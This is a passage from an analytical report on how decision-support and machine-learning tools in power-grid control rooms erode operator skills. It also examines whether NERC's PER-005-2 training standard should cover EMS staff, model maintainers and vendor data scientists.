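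The drawback is added workload. Bainbridge mentions a 1980 study in which a computer aid made performance worse because operators made the decisions anyway and then had to check the computer. A company should turn the feature off during emergencies. Some operators will also type in anything to reveal the answer, so someone has to check the entries occasionally.

These studies did not test whether deciding before seeing the advice preserves skill over months or years. Budzyń and colleagues mention cognitive forcing, a family of techniques that make people think before accepting advice, only as a topic for future research. It is still the most promising remedy for frequent judgements because it takes so little extra effort. Monthly drills are better for rare faults, since operators can't rely on those occurring on shift to get practice.

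### Which skills are most at risk

Operators are most at risk of losing mental skills that they used to practise often but now leave to a tool. This judgement is based largely on evidence from pilots, because measurements from control rooms are lacking.

| Skill | Practice on shift after the tool arrives | Risk from the tool | Most suitable remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging limits and choosing remedies | Far less than before | High | Deciding first |
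| Diagnosing misleading readings | Less, if the tool interprets them | High | Drills with varied faults |
| Balancing by hand | Already little, because of automatic generation control | Moderate | Short monthly drills |
| Switching | Continues with maintenance work | Low, unless a tool writes the switching steps | Ordinary work |
| Restoring a dead grid | Almost none, as before | Low, but rarity is a risk in itself | Simulator drills |

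Operators hired after a tool arrives have no earlier manual skill to preserve. In 1983, Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations couldn't be expected to have. If a company replaces three of its 40 operators each year, after seven years as many as 21 will never have done the job without the tool. An hour of tool-free work per shift might maintain a veteran's manual skill, but a recruit would need weeks of supervised manual work first.

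A company could track both groups by scoring each operator's first unaided attempt at an unfamiliar problem twice a year, starting before the tool goes live. Falling scores would be good evidence for the yearly evaluation that R1 requires.

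## Training for the people who maintain the tools

If operators routinely add 300 megawatts to a forecast to correct a known error, they need to know when developers have fixed that error. The person who retrained the model is best placed to tell them, but only if that person knows what operators do with the forecast. PER-005-2 requires companies to train some of the staff who support the control room, but usually not the staff who maintain its software.

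### Whom R5 covers

R5 requires companies to train outage coordinators, and staff who determine operating limits or nomograms, on how their work affects operators' tasks. This scope dates from 2007, when FERC ordered NERC to include support staff who have a direct impact on the grid in the training. Companies objected that these people make no real-time decisions and that the benefits of training them were uncertain. FERC replied that it had limited the order to people whose work directly affects reliability.

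In the same order, FERC recognised that the staff who keep the state estimator, contingency analysis and alarm processing available and up to date can also affect reliability. It was less sure how much they affect it, so it told NERC only to consider training them. NERC left them out of the training requirement, and the definition it wrote also excludes most people who maintain machine-learning models.

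| Person | Does R5 apply? |
|---|---|
| Coordinator who checks tomorrow's planned outages | Yes |
| Engineer who determines a line's operating limit | Yes |
| Engineer who enters that limit in the EMS | No |
| Engineer who keeps the state estimator running | No |
| Data scientist who maintains a wind forecast | Almost certainly not |

An operator may be unable to tell whether a mistake came from someone R5 requires to be trained or from someone it doesn't. Suppose an engineer covered by R5 correctly calculates a line's limit as 1,000 megawatts, but a colleague who isn't covered types 1,100 into the EMS. When the line carries 1,050 megawatts, the operator gets no alarm, just as if the first engineer had miscalculated.

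### How NERC decided to leave out EMS staff

The task force on the 2003 blackout had wanted IT support staff trained alongside operators. Ten years later, NERC asked its Event Analysis Subcommittee which staff the training standard should cover. The subcommittee searched a database of grid events that went back to October 2010. By May 2013 the database held over 263 events, and analysts had coded the causes of 208. NERC gave these results in its 2014 petition:

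| Group of events | Number |
|---|---|
| Events with coded causes | 208 |
| Human error or lack of training was a possible factor | 44 |
| Human error or lack of training was a contributing factor | 10 |
| Those among the 10 that involved loss of the EMS or SCADA | 6 |
| Those among the 6 that analysts put down to lack of training | 2 |

SCADA is the part of the control software that gathers readings and sends commands. The subcommittee concluded that EMS staff needed training, but not a mandatory rule. NERC's *PER-005 Standards White Paper* (2013) includes a commitment to keep monitoring these events and to reconsider if training began to appear as a cause, and a plan to ask NERC's Operating Committee for a guideline on training EMS staff. The seven grid operators that jointly supported PER-005-2 agreed with the exclusion.

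One respondent, in comments collected by NERC (2014), pointed out that if two training failures in 263 events were too few to justify mandatory training for EMS staff, they were also too few to justify it for outage coordinators and limit-setters. NERC required training for the coordinators and limit-setters anyway. According to the white paper, FERC had already decided that they needed it but had left the question open for EMS staff. The different treatment is therefore based more on FERC's 2007 order than on any evidence that one group's mistakes matter more.

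### What two events can show

Two events out of 208 is just under 1%, but with so few cases the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 3.4% (95% confidence interval). Two events in 31 months is consistent with a long-run rate of anywhere from about one a decade to nearly three a year.

Ten of the 208 events showed signs of human error or poor training. Six of those ten involved the loss of control software, so people's mistakes contributed most often to events of that kind.

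The other four events are also a problem for NERC's argument. Even if analysts had blamed all four on lack of training, they would be weak evidence that System Operators need training, yet nobody proposed exempting the operators. NERC could reply that operators already had mandatory training, which may be why so few of their failures appeared. EMS staff had no such requirement, yet analysts found only two cases. That is a fair point in favour of the exclusion, although some companies were probably training their EMS staff voluntarily.

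Events of this kind are too rare for NERC to settle the matter by waiting for more of them. If mandatory training halved the rate, from two events every 31 months to one, NERC would need about 60 years of records before the rule and another 60 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting the change at the usual significance level. It would learn more by examining individual failures closely or by testing what maintenance staff know.

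The count also covered only software that stopped working. A contingency analysis program that kept running with a wrong limit could go unrecorded until it contributed to a more serious event. Most of the machine-learning failures described earlier are of this kind.

### FERC's remark and the later record

When FERC accepted the exclusion in June 2014, it noted that the decision relied on events up to May 2013, and said NERC should reassess "if future event analyses do not support this exclusion". FERC didn't set a deadline or specify how much contrary evidence would call for a reassessment.

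Some of the later evidence supports the exclusion. According to NERC's *Analysis and Risk Mitigations for Loss of EMS Functions (2018–2020)* (2021), companies reported 220 EMS events in those three years, and none led to a loss of generation, transmission lines or customer load. NERC's *State of Reliability* (2025) reports the same for the 42 events in 2024 and gives EMS availability from 2020 to 2024 as 99.992%.

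Management or organisation was the leading root cause in 2018–2020, accounting for 67 of the 203 events that analysts had processed. This category includes poor planning, supervision and change management. It might cover an event in which an engineer changed a setting without warning the control room, even if training would have prevented the mistake. From 2020 to 2024, software was the largest contributor, followed by communications and maintenance. Maintenance failures typically occurred when nobody had updated the software's settings to match changes in the system.

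In one event from the 2025 report, a company replaced a failed clock, configured its network time incorrectly, and lost all monitoring and control. NERC concluded that operators and support staff must understand the consequences of such an error. Both reports also advise companies to develop and train skilled in-house staff, partly so that they can learn from software vendors. NERC therefore still thinks these people need training, but it advises this rather than requiring it.

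The event counts have also become harder to interpret. Since April 2019, NERC's reporting standard has clearly required a report only when a control centre completely loses monitoring or control for at least 30 minutes. Reported losses of the state estimator or contingency analysis were 60% lower in 2020 than in 2018. NERC thinks companies now believe they don't have to report partial losses, so the drop is weak evidence that the software improved.

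The strongest reason to reassess the exclusion is a blackout on 13 November 2025, described in WECC and NERC's *November 13 Wyoming Disturbance* (2026). PacifiCorp, a utility, was about to take a 500-kilovolt line out of service for planned work. Its contingency analysis program showed no violations. PacifiCorp didn't know that the program's alarms weren't enabled and that wrong parameters were masking the results. When it opened the line, power shifted onto a parallel line, which tripped within 0.4 seconds. Within six seconds, part of the grid had separated and collapsed. The blackout affected about 250,000 customers, some for up to 9.5 hours.

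Nobody could have intervened in six seconds, so the operators could only have prevented the blackout before the switching, when they were relying on the program. WECC and NERC also found persistent faults in contingency analysis that nobody had fully resolved. Staff used workarounds to keep the studies running, and operators lost confidence in the results for that part of the grid.

This tool didn't use machine learning, and the summary of causes doesn't list the training of its maintainers among them. An automatic check that the alarms were on might have helped more than a training course. But the blackout shows how much damage can follow when control software keeps running with wrong settings, and the 2013 count was poorly suited to measuring that damage. NERC appears not to have published a reassessment of the exclusion since FERC's remark, and the standard hasn't changed.

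### An engineer who retrains a model that sets limits

Suppose a Transmission Operator uses a machine-learning model to set the power limit for a group of lines every hour, based on the temperature and which power plants are running. An engineer retrains the model each quarter. After one update, the limit on hot afternoons rises from 900 to 960 megawatts, and operators start allowing the extra 60 megawatts.

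Whether R5 covers the engineer depends on who "determines" the limit. If the model's figure goes straight to the operators' screens, the best answer is the engineer who chose the training data and approved the new version. FERC allows companies reasonable discretion over who fits the definition, but a company would struggle to defend the conclusion that nobody determines a limit that operators have to follow.

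If a second engineer reviews every figure and can reject it, the reviewer determines the limit. The engineer who retrains the model is then more like the EMS staff whom NERC left out of PER-005. The company would have a weaker case for leaving that engineer out if the reviewer had approved 2,000 figures without checking any of them.

Treating the engineer as covered would take little effort. R5 training would explain how an extra 60 megawatts affects the time operators have to act when flow exceeds the limit. But it wouldn't necessarily teach the engineer to check whether the tool's training data included hot afternoons when a plant was out of service.

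R5 almost certainly wouldn't apply if the same engineer retrained a wind forecasting model, because a forecast is neither a limit nor an outage assessment. But a forecast 900 megawatts too high, as in the earlier reserve example, could do more harm than a limit 60 megawatts too high.

### A vendor's data scientist

Suppose a grid company buys its wind forecast from a vendor whose data scientist maintains the same product for 20 such companies. PER-005-2 doesn't bind software vendors, so any duty to train the data scientist would fall on the vendor's customers.

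R5 probably doesn't create that duty. The definition refers to "individuals" without specifying who employs them, so an outside engineer hired to set a company's daily limits might count. But in its order, FERC discusses which of a company's own employees fit the definition, and the data scientist sets no limits for anyone. Covering the data scientist would also be impractical, since it could mean 20 courses based on 20 task lists, each with its own yearly evaluation.

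The data scientist may still be the first to know about a change that matters to operators. For example, the product might show a gap in the forecast when weather readings are missing. If the data scientist changes it to reuse the last reading instead, operators in all 20 control rooms lose their clearest sign that the feed has stopped.

A company can use its contract to require the vendor to describe such changes before installing them, explain how they affect what operators see, and let the company delay an update. Someone in-house still has to understand the vendor's notice and pass it on to the trainers, which is a good reason to follow NERC's advice about learning from vendors.

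Grid companies already have trouble with outside firms. NERC (2026) posted a lesson in June 2026 about a loss of telecommunications caused by a lack of contractor oversight. External communications providers were linked to 13 of the 231 EMS events longer than 30 minutes between 2020 and 2024, although NERC doesn't currently consider their effect on EMS outages significant. Neither the lesson nor the event count covers vendors of machine-learning models, but a company that depends on such a vendor also has to supervise work it doesn't do itself.

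### The case for company policy

A rule based on job descriptions could quickly become outdated because companies obtain and maintain models in such different ways. One company might have an engineer who retrains a model every quarter, while another uses software that retrains itself every night. A rule about "staff who retrain models" would not apply to the second company, where nobody does that job. A company's own policy could name a person responsible for each model, whoever built it and however it changes.

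The evidence on causes also partly supports company policy. If poor planning and change management cause more failures than lack of knowledge does, having a second person test each update may do more good than a course. A mandatory course would also create more records to keep. In 2010, two Georgia companies, GSOC and GTC, argued that extending the training rules to more staff would take time away from supporting operators and could make the grid less reliable.

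A short, sensible policy could require the person responsible for each model to tell the trainers what has changed before each release and, each year, to spend one shift in the control room and attend one drill in which the model fails. With six models, an eight-hour shift and a four-hour drill would take 72 hours of staff time a year. The drill would probably teach model developers more about operators' needs than a lecture on the task list, because they would see which errors operators notice and miss.

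The case for leaving training to company policy is convincing for the vendor's data scientist, because a contract can bind the vendor and a training standard can't. The case is weaker for the engineer whose model sets limits directly. R5 already covers people who determine limits by other methods, and switching to a model shouldn't remove the training requirement.

Company policy is also least effective at companies that neglect their tools. A company that tolerates known faults in its contingency analysis may not enforce a policy on model updates either.
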